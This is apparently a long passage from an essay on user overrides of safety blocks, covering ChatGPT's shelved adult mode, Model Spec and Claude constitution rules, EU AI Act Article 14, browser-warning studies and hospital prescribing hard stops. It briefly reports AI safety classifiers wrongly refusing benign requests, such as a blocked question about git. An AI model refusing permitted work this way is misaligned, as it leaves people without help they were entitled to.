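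Users would have had to opt in by verifying their age and then changing a setting. Illegal material, non-consensual content and anything harmful involving minors would have stayed off limits. If OpenAI couldn't confidently tell somebody's age, ChatGPT would treat them as under 18. A wrongly classified adult could have overruled that decision, but only by proving their age.

*Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports the criticism that followed. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that parents wouldn't trust the age filters, and the lawyer Jenny Kim accused OpenAI of using people "like guinea pigs". Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and would keep putting teenagers' safety ahead of their freedom. OpenAI had already changed its Model Spec in February 2025 to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts.

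OpenAI missed the December date, reportedly after Altman told staff to focus on more urgent improvements. It postponed the feature again in March 2026, then shelved it indefinitely later that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, describes several objections. OpenAI's advisers feared that sexual conversations would encourage unhealthy emotional attachments, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees couldn't see how the project fitted the company's mission. Investors thought it offered too little profit for the damage it could do to OpenAI's reputation.

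Engineers also struggled to train the model to produce legal sexual material without producing illegal scenarios, and the system for predicting users' ages misclassified about one in ten people in internal tests.

These objections don't all justify the same restriction. Mill would agree that children who get past an age check should be protected, and better age checks would address that problem. The advisers' worry about attachment also applies to verified adults. Withholding the feature from them for their own good is hard paternalism, unless the attachment makes their later choices less voluntary. It might, particularly for someone who is lonely or ill, but that claim needs evidence. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it would do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. It has not announced the feature's return in its release notes up to August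 2026.

### Which rules users may change

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that separate adjustable behaviour from fixed limits. OpenAI's Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. OpenAI adopted the current order of these levels in September 2025 and has noted no change to it in later updates, the latest from 18 August 2026.

| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
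| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | Don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The business that built the product | A shop's chatbot discusses only its goods |
| User | The user, by asking explicitly, if the business allows it | Be objective |
| Guideline | The user, even by implication | Don't swear |

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Changing the model's factual stance requires an explicit instruction, so that the stance doesn't drift without the user noticing. The Spec puts as many rules as possible at the guideline level, expressly to avoid being paternalistic. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants few rules that users and businesses can't change, mostly covering catastrophic risks,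 direct physical harm, illegality and attempts to undermine the order of authority.

This division only partly follows the harm principle. Users may ask the model to insult them, overriding its usual rule against abuse, but nobody may get help making a bomb. Mill would approve of both rules. The rule about emotional reliance, which OpenAI added at the root level in October 2025, departs from the principle because even a competent adult who wants an AI companion to encourage dependence can't waive it. The rules for teenagers aged 13 to 17, added that December, go further and include refusing to take part in dangerous activities or help hide harm. They are easier to defend because of the users' age.

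Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. When it announced a new constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, the company said it reserves fixed rules called "hard constraints" for a few high-stakes behaviours. These concern dangers such as weapons capable of mass casualties and sexual material involving children, and none exists only to protect an adult user from a private risk. Outside these constraints, the constitution as published in January 2026 lets businesses adjust Claude's defaults and lets users adjust some of them within limits the business sets. For example, users can ask for harsh feedback, or ask Claude to stop recommending professional help when they discuss personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk. If a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally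 lean towards autonomy.

That rule would serve the first person in the fasting example well, but deciding whether there are "no signs of risk" again requires guessing. A model that has read the whole conversation may guess better than a classifier that has seen one message, and it can ask the user a question before deciding.

Neither document gives users a right to overrule a separate safety classifier. OpenAI notes that the Spec describes only the model, while the full product also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A user may therefore have permission to change a default and still be blocked in a way that no instruction to the model can change.

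### Who may override under EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to override "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes certain systems used in areas such as recruitment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. The overseers must also be able to stop the system safely, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much.

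The power belongs to these overseers, not to everyone the system affects. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If an AI system rejects a job applicant, a recruiter assigned to oversee it can reverse the rejection, but Article 14 gives the applicant no such power. It also gives ChatGPT subscribers no right to turn off a safety router. As quoted by VDE, a German technology association, the Act's definition of an organisation or person using AI excludes personal, non-professional use.

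Mill's argument supports overrides that let competent adults take risks with their own lives, whereas Article 14 provides for overrides by trained people to protect the health, safety and rights of others. Protecting others sometimes means making it harder to act on the system's output. For example, at least two competent people must normally separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before an organisation acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

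These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their designs later change significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

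## How people respond to browser warnings they can dismiss

The EU's rules give trained overseers the power to override, whereas web browsers give it to every user. When a browser suspects that a page is dangerous, it usually shows a soft block, which is a warning that the user can dismiss. Researchers have recorded millions of users' decisions about whether to dismiss these warnings.

Browsers show malware warnings before sites that try to install harmful software, and phishing warnings before sites that imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. Certificate warnings are less clear-cut. A site proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document issued by an organisation the browser trusts. If the certificate has expired or belongs to another site, somebody may be intercepting the connection or the site's owner may have set it up badly, and the browser usually can't distinguish between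 the two.

### Noticing, understanding, believing and acting

For a warning to work, the user must notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) looked for the step at which phishing warnings failed. They brought 60 people into a laboratory for what seemed to be a study of online shopping. The participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap gadget from eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the researchers sent them an email that appeared to come from the shop and linked to an imitation login page.

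Of the ten participants whose browsers showed no warning, nine were tricked into typing in their login details. Nine of the ten who were given a passive warning in Internet Explorer, a small box that offered no choice, were also tricked. The box could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing dismissed it by accident. Six of these ten missed it at least once.

Active warnings, which interrupt users and make them choose, worked much better than passive ones, and 79% of participants heeded them. None of the 20 Firefox users gave away their details, but 9 of the 20 people who saw Internet Explorer's active warning did. Those nine had noticed the warning, but only about half of the Internet Explorer group understood what it meant, compared with 17 of the 20 Firefox users. The warning also resembled Internet Explorer's screen for faulty certificates, which several people said they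 always ignored.

Nearly everyone who ignored a warning said they didn't trust it. One person who did trust it went ahead anyway because the browser offered a way to continue, explaining, "I figured it couldn't be that bad". An override button can therefore make a serious block look trivial.

People could also do the right thing without understanding why. Two participants stayed safe without reading the warning. They closed it, clicked the link in the email again, and repeated this four or five times before deciding that the site was broken. Almost a third of those who heeded the warnings thought that their real orders would be cancelled as a result.

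### Why the laboratory exaggerated the problem

Certificate warnings often failed to stop people in early experiments. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) summarises one by Sunshine and colleagues (2009), in which 100 people encountered certificate warnings while looking up information on websites. On their bank's site, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through the warning, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a more elaborate one. The rates were slightly higher on a library's website, where less was at stake.

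Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative group and again found high click-through rates, 80% for Firefox 3.5 and 72% for Internet Explorer 7. But when asked why, 46% said they had felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The researchers concluded that the laboratory setting had inflated the rates in both studies. A 2007 experiment also suggests this. In that experiment, 53% of participants clicked through a warning on a banking site, but only 36% of those logging in with their own passwords did.

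### Twenty-five million warnings

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by studying what people did on their own computers, using statistics that Chrome and Firefox collect from users who agree to share them. They counted 25,405,944 warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. The click-through rate is the share of displayed warnings that users dismiss to continue.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
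|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most of these rates are far below the laboratory figures. More than three quarters of users heeded the malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always correct, so those who clicked through were usually taking a real risk. Users dismissed certificate warnings, which are wrong much more often, at a much higher rate. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people could tell a false alarm from an attack. Nobody knows which certificate warnings came from real attacks, so the 70.2% can't be split into separate override rates for harmless cases (a) and harmful cases (m).

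Chrome users dismissed certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Chrome required one click and Firefox three, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that this explained the difference. Malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to dismiss in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet Chrome users still dismissed them more often. Also, 84% of Firefox users who got through the first two steps of dismissing a certificate warning completed the third. They seem to have decided once and then clicked as many times as necessary.

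The design of the warning probably explains more of the 37-percentage-point gap between Firefox and Chrome. Firefox showed a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted". When Google briefly ran a version of this warning in Chrome, the share of warnings that users heeded rose to 44%, and in a follow-up experiment, design accounted for a third to a half of the gap. Chrome also removed the button for dismissing the warning on some important sites, where people might have been especially careful, but Akhawe and Felt calculated that this could account for at most 15 of the 37 points.

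Some of the gap may have come from how warnings were counted. Unlike Chrome, Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site. A user who turns back from one faulty site and visits a second one nine times would see two warnings in Firefox and dismiss one, a rate of 50%. The same behaviour in Chrome would produce ten warnings and nine dismissals, a rate of 90%. Any company that publishes an override rate for its classifier will face the same problem if users can retry a blocked request.

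The wording also mattered when people could see it. Chrome's main text explained what was wrong with the certificate. Users dismissed 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, the most common fault, but only 57.4% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox put the explanation in a second box, and people who reached that box continued at similar rates whatever the fault. Hardly anybody looked for more information. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details".

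The share of Chrome's malware warnings that users overrode ranged from 11.2% in some weeks to 24.9% in others. Akhawe and Felt suspect that the rate varied because Chrome blocked a whole page if any part of it, such as an advertisement, came from a listed site. People who saw a warning on a page they knew, such as a famous news site, might reasonably have thought it was a mistake. Firefox gave users less reason to override because it silently removed the bad part and displayed the rest, and its rate hardly changed from week to week.

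Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, dismissed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux users face less malware, but Linux doesn't stop them from typing a password into a fake site. This is a reason for caution about giving experts easier overrides on the assumption that they will use them better.

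### Steering people who don't understand the choice

Google then tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) replaced the jargon with a short message that attackers might be trying to steal your information from the site, for example passwords, messages or credit cards. The researchers tested this message and the text from four existing browser warnings using 7,537 survey responses.

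Chrome's new certificate warning text mostly failed to help people understand the risk. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might result in malware or in a hacker reading the email. The second answer is correct, because a certificate warning concerns the connection. With the new text, 49.2% answered correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 37.7% with the old text. When asked what information was at risk on a particular site, most people overestimated and chose "all of the above", whichever warning they saw. They did rate an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site, which makes sense because banks rarely misconfigure their certificates.

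The new design, however, changed people's behavior. It made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind the word "Advanced". Felt and colleagues use the term "opinionated design" for visual cues that promote a recommended choice. In a month-long experiment on pre-release versions of Chrome, they measured adherence, the share of warnings after which the user does not continue.

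| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone had almost no effect on adherence, while the new design added about 26 percentage points. After Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% around the end of the year.

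Click-through fell by about two fifths, from 63% to 38%, but the researchers couldn't tell how many of the people who turned back had escaped an attack and how many had given up on a harmless site. If the design deterred the same share of people facing attacks as of people visiting harmless sites, it left a/m unchanged and made the soft block behave more like a hard one. That helps when an override was doing more harm than good, but otherwise it loses part of the override's benefit. In the worked example, cutting both override rates by two fifths would shrink the harmful override's net loss from 11,204 to about 6,700 and the useful one's net gain from 1,097 to about 660.

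Felt and colleagues wanted users to understand the warning or, failing that, to heed it. Feinberg's soft paternalism partly supports this approach, since a person who doesn't know what the danger is hasn't really accepted it. The browser also still lets users proceed, which is more respectful than a hard block.

But the hidden link also affects people who understand the risk, and it works partly by being hard to find. Felt and colleagues worried about this. They wanted to convince users rather than trick them, and they watched Chrome's help pages for complaints from people who couldn't find the way past the warning, but found none. This is fairly weak evidence, because someone who thinks a site is blocked may leave or open another browser. Making the safe button prominent seems easy to defend, but hiding the other option is harder to justify, particularly for a warning that is often wrong.

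### Habituation

People pay less attention to a warning after they have seen it many times, an effect called habituation. Akhawe and Felt saw signs of it in Chrome, where people dismissed the most common certificate warning more often and faster than any other. About half of those who clicked through any certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds.

*From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) measured habituation in 25 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks activity in different parts of the brain. Areas related to attention habituated less when a warning's appearance kept changing. A second experiment tracked the mouse movements of 80 people on their own computers and also found less habituation to changing warnings.

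Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer. They scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 40 different warnings four times each, mixed with ordinary software screens. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the others varied by turning red, gaining a symbol, jiggling or zooming. Responses in the brain's visual areas weakened with repetition, and people's eyes settled on fewer points. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. (An earlier paper, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), reported that single-session studies are a valid stand-in for longer ones like this.)

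The team also ran a three-week trial on students' own Android phones, because looking at 260 pictures in a scanner is not much like using a computer. Every weekday the students chose three apps from an unfamiliar app store, installed them and ranked them. Before each download, a warning listed the app's permissions. The students saw about five of these warnings a day. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and had used a quiz to check that they knew this list.

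The students at first rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. The students knew the rules, so ignorance doesn't explain the decline. Some may have sensibly concluded that they could ignore the warnings, because nothing bad happened when they did. But both groups had that experience, so the 21-point difference between them is good evidence that attention matters.

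Chrome's certificate warning, by contrast, stayed effective for months, probably because people saw it less often. Most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month, while the students saw about a hundred times as many. Clinicians, who may see prescribing alerts all day, have a similar problem, known as alert fatigue.

*The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments on how habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell them apart. Counting only security warnings may therefore understate people's exposure. The effect is smaller when the two look different or require different responses. A company that uses the same pop-up to announce a new feature and to report a blocked request is probably training its users to ignore both.

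Browsers can also reduce repetition by remembering people's decisions, but this can make a mistake permanent. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt (2016) tested six rules for how long a browser should remember that a user had dismissed a certificate warning, and found substantial differences between them. They argue that repeating a warning the user considers false undermines trust in the browser without making anyone safer. But users should also get a chance to change their minds.

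Habituation doesn't fully explain how people respond to warnings, though. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. Users' reasons for continuing or turning back were varied and depended on the situation. The study found no single dominant problem with modern warnings, habituation included, and concluded that designers would have to fix many smaller misunderstandings. That seems plausible for warnings that people rarely see and that have been redesigned over many years. People could still become habituated to a new kind of warning that appears every hour.

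### When the site removes the button

On some sites, users can't click through a certificate warning. A site can send browsers an instruction called HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which makes them refuse insecure connections to it for as long as the site specifies. If the certificate fails during that time, the browser shows an error page with no way to continue. Since a browser can't know the instruction before its first visit, browser makers also ship a built-in list of sites whose owners want this protection.

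In 2013, Chrome had a list of sites whose certificate warnings users could not bypass. The list and a related feature covered sites such as Google, PayPal and Twitter. Akhawe and Felt found that users could not bypass 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of those in Firefox, which had no such list at the time.

It can make sense for a website to decide what risks its visitors can take, because the site's owner has information that they lack. By turning on HSTS, the owner promises to keep the certificate in order, so a failure is more likely to mean an attack than it would on a neglected hobby site. That makes p higher, and H is often higher too. The harm can also reach people other than the visitor. Somebody who breaks into an email account can read other people's messages and write to all the account holder's contacts, and a payment company may have to cover a theft.

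The visitor also has little to gain from clicking through. A person who types in their bank's address wants to reach the bank, and clicking through might take them to someone else, so they are much like Mill's man on the unsafe bridge. The case for stopping them is weaker when they only want to read a public page. And if the owner forgets to renew the certificate, every visitor is locked out, including those who know what went wrong. But the owner loses visitors until the certificate is renewed, and so has a strong incentive to renew it. Users blocked by an AI classifier can't count on the company having a similar incentive, because it may hardly notice the loss of a few wrongly refused requests.

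### Chrome's new default warning

In 2026 Chrome began showing everyone a new warning about sites that use HTTP, the older, unencrypted version of the HTTPS protocol for loading web pages. Anyone who controls part of the network can read or change a page sent over HTTP. Chrome used to show a passive warning, a "Not Secure" label in the address bar, after connecting to the site. Users often never saw it because many HTTP pages immediately redirect to an HTTPS page.

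*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that Chrome would ask users for permission before connecting to a site over insecure HTTP. This had been an optional setting since 2022. The plan was to turn it on by default in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who use Chrome's enhanced protection, and in October for everyone else. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on 21 October that the setting was on by default for all users.

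Google waited to warn Chrome users about visits to pages without HTTPS until the warnings would be rare. In 2015 only 30% to 45% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS, so warning about the rest would have interrupted people intolerably often. By around 2020 the share had risen to between 95% and 99% and levelled off. Even then, warning about every remaining visit would have interrupted people roughly once in 50 page visits.

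Thompson and colleagues describe several ways of reducing the number of warnings further. Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for an HTTP site that the user visits regularly. By default, it also doesn't warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page or a company's internal site, because certificates for those are difficult to get and an attacker would have to be on the same local network. Google also asked the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic to switch to HTTPS. In a trial with a small percentage of users, the median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

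That is more often than the monthly certificate warning and far less often than the five a day that wore down the students. Thompson and colleagues don't report how many people choose "Continue to site", so it is not yet clear whether the warning works. Users can also turn it off in the settings, which overrides every future warning at once.

### What carries over to AI classifiers

A browser warning often reports a technical fact that somebody can check, such as an expired certificate or a site's lack of HTTPS support, and the site's owner can fix the problem. An AI classifier judges what text means or what somebody might do with an answer. The message that blocked Helton's question about git named a category of forbidden content but gave no fact that Helton could have checked or corrected.

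The contrast isn't absolute, because users can sometimes check the fact behind a warning and still not know whether they are in danger. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on an issuer with a type of cryptographic key called ECDSA P-256. Anyone can look up whether a site is affected, but that doesn't show whether an attacker is exploiting the key, and the owner of an honest site may just have missed the deadline.

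A more important difference is that, in the browser studies, the person who dismisses the warning is the attacker's potential victim and would rather be safe. Blue buttons and changing colours can help that person pause, but they would not deter the poisoner. The click-through rates are therefore much better evidence about accidents and risks to oneself than about deliberate misuse.

A fast click can also mean different things depending on what the user already knows. A visitor to a site with a broken certificate usually doesn't know whether someone is intercepting the connection, whereas the nurse with the sedation question may be right to dismiss a warning in two seconds. Speed is a worse sign when a user approves a long command that an agent wrote, because the user has to read the command to get the relevant information.

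The findings on frequency should transfer fairly well to AI classifiers, since they concern human attention rather than web technology. One classifier for weapons-related requests flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's traffic. If flags were spread evenly, somebody who sent 100 requests a day would see one about every 20 days, rare enough to get their attention. But flags will cluster among people such as biologists, who may see them daily. A coding agent that asks for approval before every risky step could easily exceed the students' five warnings a day. Designers can slow people down with delays or by requiring typed reasons, but removing false alarms deals with the cause. Google could ask thousands of website owners to help with this, whereas only the company that runs an AI classifier can reduce its false alarms.

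## Soft and hard stops in hospital prescribing

When a hospital doctor dismisses a warning about a prescription, the patient is the one at risk. Researchers have therefore checked thousands of dismissed warnings against medical records, and some hospitals have tried using warnings that doctors cannot dismiss.

### How a prescribing alert arises

When a clinician orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record for allergies, possible drug interactions, unusual doses, duplicate orders, and conditions such as poor kidney function that make a drug riskier. If the order matches one of the software's rules, an alert appears, often just as the clinician signs. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, an article about a 2018 review by Powers and colleagues at Yale University, reports that 6% to 8% of orders trigger an alert.

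Most American hospitals buy these rules from a software company. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review in the US government's *Making Healthcare Safer IV* series, explains how this happened. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers at a few leading hospitals wrote their own alerts and adjusted them until they worked. A 2009 law then created an incentive programme for hospitals to adopt certified electronic records, and the programme later required them to switch on allergy and drug interaction checks. As a result, commercial alerts spread quickly, but they fit local needs less well than the alerts hospitals had written themselves.

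A passive alert displays information and requires no response from the clinician. Soft and hard stops are the hospital versions of soft and hard blocks. A soft stop requires the clinician to acknowledge it and sometimes give a reason, while only a third party can lift a hard stop, if anyone can. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives the example of having to call a pharmacist or a medical specialist. Some hospital staff use the terms more loosely. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a "hard stop" is any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on, which would include many soft stops as defined here.

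### Why a high override rate can be a good sign

The override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss in order to continue, is usually high. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

Whether that is a problem depends on how many of the alerts were relevant. The *Making Healthcare Safer IV* review cites an analysis of 17 studies in which between 8% and 83% of alerts were clinically relevant, with most results between 20% and 40%. Clinicians with perfect judgement would override 70% of alerts in a hospital where 30% were relevant, and 92% where only 8% were. An override rate of 90% could therefore mean that clinicians are judging the alerts very well or that they are paying almost no attention to them.

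A low override rate can also mislead. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who seemed to accept an alert entered the same prescription again later, so it counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

### Checking the overrides one by one

Someone has to read the patients' records to find out whether overrides are justified. Researchers at a 793-bed teaching hospital did this for a sample of overrides from a three-year period. Clinicians there had overridden 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers judged about 60% of the sampled overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert.

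| Reason for the alert | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|
| Patient already has an order for the drug | 98% |
| Recorded allergy | 96.5% |
| Hospital prefers a different drug | 82.5% |
| Different drug advised because of age | 26.4% |
| Different drug advised because of kidney function | 2.2% |

The hospital could probably have deleted most of its duplicate-drug alerts without harming anyone, but not its kidney alerts, because clinicians who overrode those were nearly always wrong.

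The researchers assessed only the overrides, so these figures don't show how well clinicians separated correct alerts from false alarms. In the earlier calculation, a/m is the override rate for false alarms divided by the override rate for correct alerts. Suppose the overall figures of 73.3% and 60% apply to the same set of alerts. If every alert that clinicians obeyed was correct, they overrode all the false alarms and 52% of the correct alerts, so a/m was 1.9. If every alert they obeyed was a false alarm, a/m was 0.62, which is worse than overriding at random. To narrow this range, the researchers would have had to judge a sample of the obeyed alerts too.

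In a second study, staff in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts between July 2016 and April 2017. Two pharmacists independently judged 2,448 of these overrides against written criteria. They agreed on 92% and finally classed 81.6% as appropriate.

Many of the appropriate overrides relied on facts that the software lacked or mishandled. Doctors switching a patient from one blood thinner to another got interaction alerts because the software treated the old drug as if it would continue. Others got allergy alerts when they ordered paracetamol, but in about 90% of those cases the recorded allergy was to a combination product, such as paracetamol with the opioid oxycodone, so paracetamol may not have caused the reaction. The software also warned about failing kidneys when the patient's kidneys were already recovering.

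The alerts that staff in these units overrode least often had the highest share of inappropriate overrides. Staff overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but 85.7% of the overrides that the pharmacists reviewed were inappropriate. This would happen if the alerts were usually right, since most of the few overrides would then be mistakes. Staff overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and a high proportion of those overrides were appropriate because half concerned routine salts such as potassium. Kidney alerts were therefore among the least useful at this second hospital, although they had been among the most useful at the first. A company can't assume that a category of warning deserves a hard block because it did elsewhere.

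### What happened to the patients

The Boston researchers also looked for adverse drug events, meaning injuries caused by a medicine. They found 16.5 possible or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjusting for age, sex and severity of illness, they estimated that the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override.

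That is good evidence that the pharmacists' judgements tracked real risk, but weaker evidence of how much harm the overrides caused. Reviewers called only 4 of the 56 events definite, and the other 52 could have had another cause. Thirty-six of the events were changes in the heart's electrical rhythm, which the researchers counted once they passed a set limit but other studies might not have counted. One patient had a cardiac arrest after a doctor overrode an interaction alert and died a few days later, but the patient's heart rhythm was already abnormal on admission. The researchers could show that overrides were associated with harm, but not that they caused it.

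Even so, the results suggest that hospitals would do better to focus on the kinds of alert that clinicians wrongly override than to try to lower the overall override rate. Forcing clinicians to obey more alerts of every kind would mostly interfere with decisions that were already right.

### Alert fatigue

Frequent alerts may also make clinicians worse at judging each one because they get used to them, which hospitals call alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a study of nurses in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10.

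Doctors who see the most alerts seem to override a larger share of them. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 alerts about drugs that were risky for patients with weak kidneys. Forty prescribers, 7% of the total, received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them. The other prescribers overrode 70% on average. Of the 289 overrides the researchers checked, only 29.4% were appropriate, and the share was slightly lower among the most frequent overriders.

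Besides fatigue, another possible explanation is that busy prescribers had more patients for whom the alerts were wrong, although the low share of appropriate overrides is evidence against that here. When Brigham and Women's replaced its own software with a commercial system in 2015, the number of alerts rose about fivefold and clinicians overrode certain types more often. But the new alerts were also less relevant, so clinicians might have overridden more of them even if they had read them all in full.

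Researchers have struggled to separate the two because they rarely measure fatigue directly. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found high override rates but no consistent measure of fatigue. The *Making Healthcare Safer IV* review found only very low-strength evidence that these systems cause a lot of alert fatigue. The phone and brain-scan experiments on security warnings make the effect plausible, but an override rate alone is not enough to infer it.

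### The trial of a nearly hard stop

When clinicians wrongly override an important alert, one remedy is to prevent overrides. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this in a randomised trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. They studied the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both have a higher risk of serious bleeding, but some need both.

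The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In the first group, a nearly hard stop blocked a clinician's order for one drug if the patient was on the other. According to The People's Pharmacy, the clinician then had to check with a pharmacist to go ahead. The second group continued with standard practice, which doctorrw (2010), in *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams*, describes as "the old fashioned method", in which a pharmacist phoned to express concern after the clinician entered the order. Both groups therefore had access to a pharmacist, but only clinicians in the first group had to talk to one before the order could go ahead.

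The trial began in August 2006. Penn Medicine reports that the clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, 342 of which triggered alerts. The researchers counted a response as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group.

The hard stop also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it promptly, two of them waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The longest delay was three days, according to IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The People's Pharmacy suggests that interrupted prescribers became distracted and didn't return to the order. In some cases the alert led a clinician to stop warfarin by accident. The university's review board, which protects research participants, ended the trial after about six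 months. Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients came to harm.

Both the benefit and the harm are hard to weigh. If clinicians in the hard-stop group had responded like the others, there would have been about 26 successes instead of 111. The stop therefore prevented or postponed roughly 85 orders and caused four known delays, or about 21 orders for each delay. The researchers measured orders, so this seemingly favorable ratio doesn't show how many of the 85 patients would have bled. Their definition of success also included clinicians who gave up on a drug that the patient needed, so a hard stop can score very well on this measure while doing harm.

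The trial still shows how much more effective a hard stop is than a request. The *Making Healthcare Safer IV* review discusses it alongside another randomised trial, which tested soft stops for drugs that patients on warfarin shouldn't take and showed no clear effect.

### Hard stops for other problems

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops, including hard stops for scans, laboratory tests and paperwork. Between 79% and 88% of the studies found an improvement, depending on the type of measure. Results for patients' health were weaker, with TechTarget reporting improvement in about half of the studies that focused on health.

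Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, and hard stops did better in three. In one of those three, a hard stop on unnecessary repeat laboratory tests saved significantly more money than a soft stop. In the fourth study, doctors renewed orders for physical restraints on time more often with either kind of alert, with no difference between the two. None of the studies compared how often patients were injured. Hard stops are better at changing what clinicians do, but that is useful only when the alert is right.

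Some clinicians found ways around the blocks. After one hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before finishing a note, they recorded it no more often than before, and some avoided the template. Researchers in another study suspected that staff entered false values to stay below the level that triggered a block. Doctors faced with a compulsory pain assessment often clicked through by the fastest route, even when this produced contradictory records. A soft stop at least records that the clinician disagreed, whereas a hard stop that people evade with false data can leave the hospital with less protection and a less accurate record.

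Three of the ten studies that asked about clinicians' experience found poor acceptance. Where acceptance was better, researchers credited repeated testing with users and quick responses to complaints, and one team thought the rarity of the hard stops had helped.

The *Making Healthcare Safer IV* review describes a much more successful use of hard stops. Chemotherapy can reactivate hepatitis B in people who carry the virus, so one system used hard stops to make sure doctors tested for it first. Screening rates were 99.3% with the hard stops and 40.2% without them, and preventive treatment rates were 95.8% and 39.2%. Severe flare-ups of liver disease also became less common.

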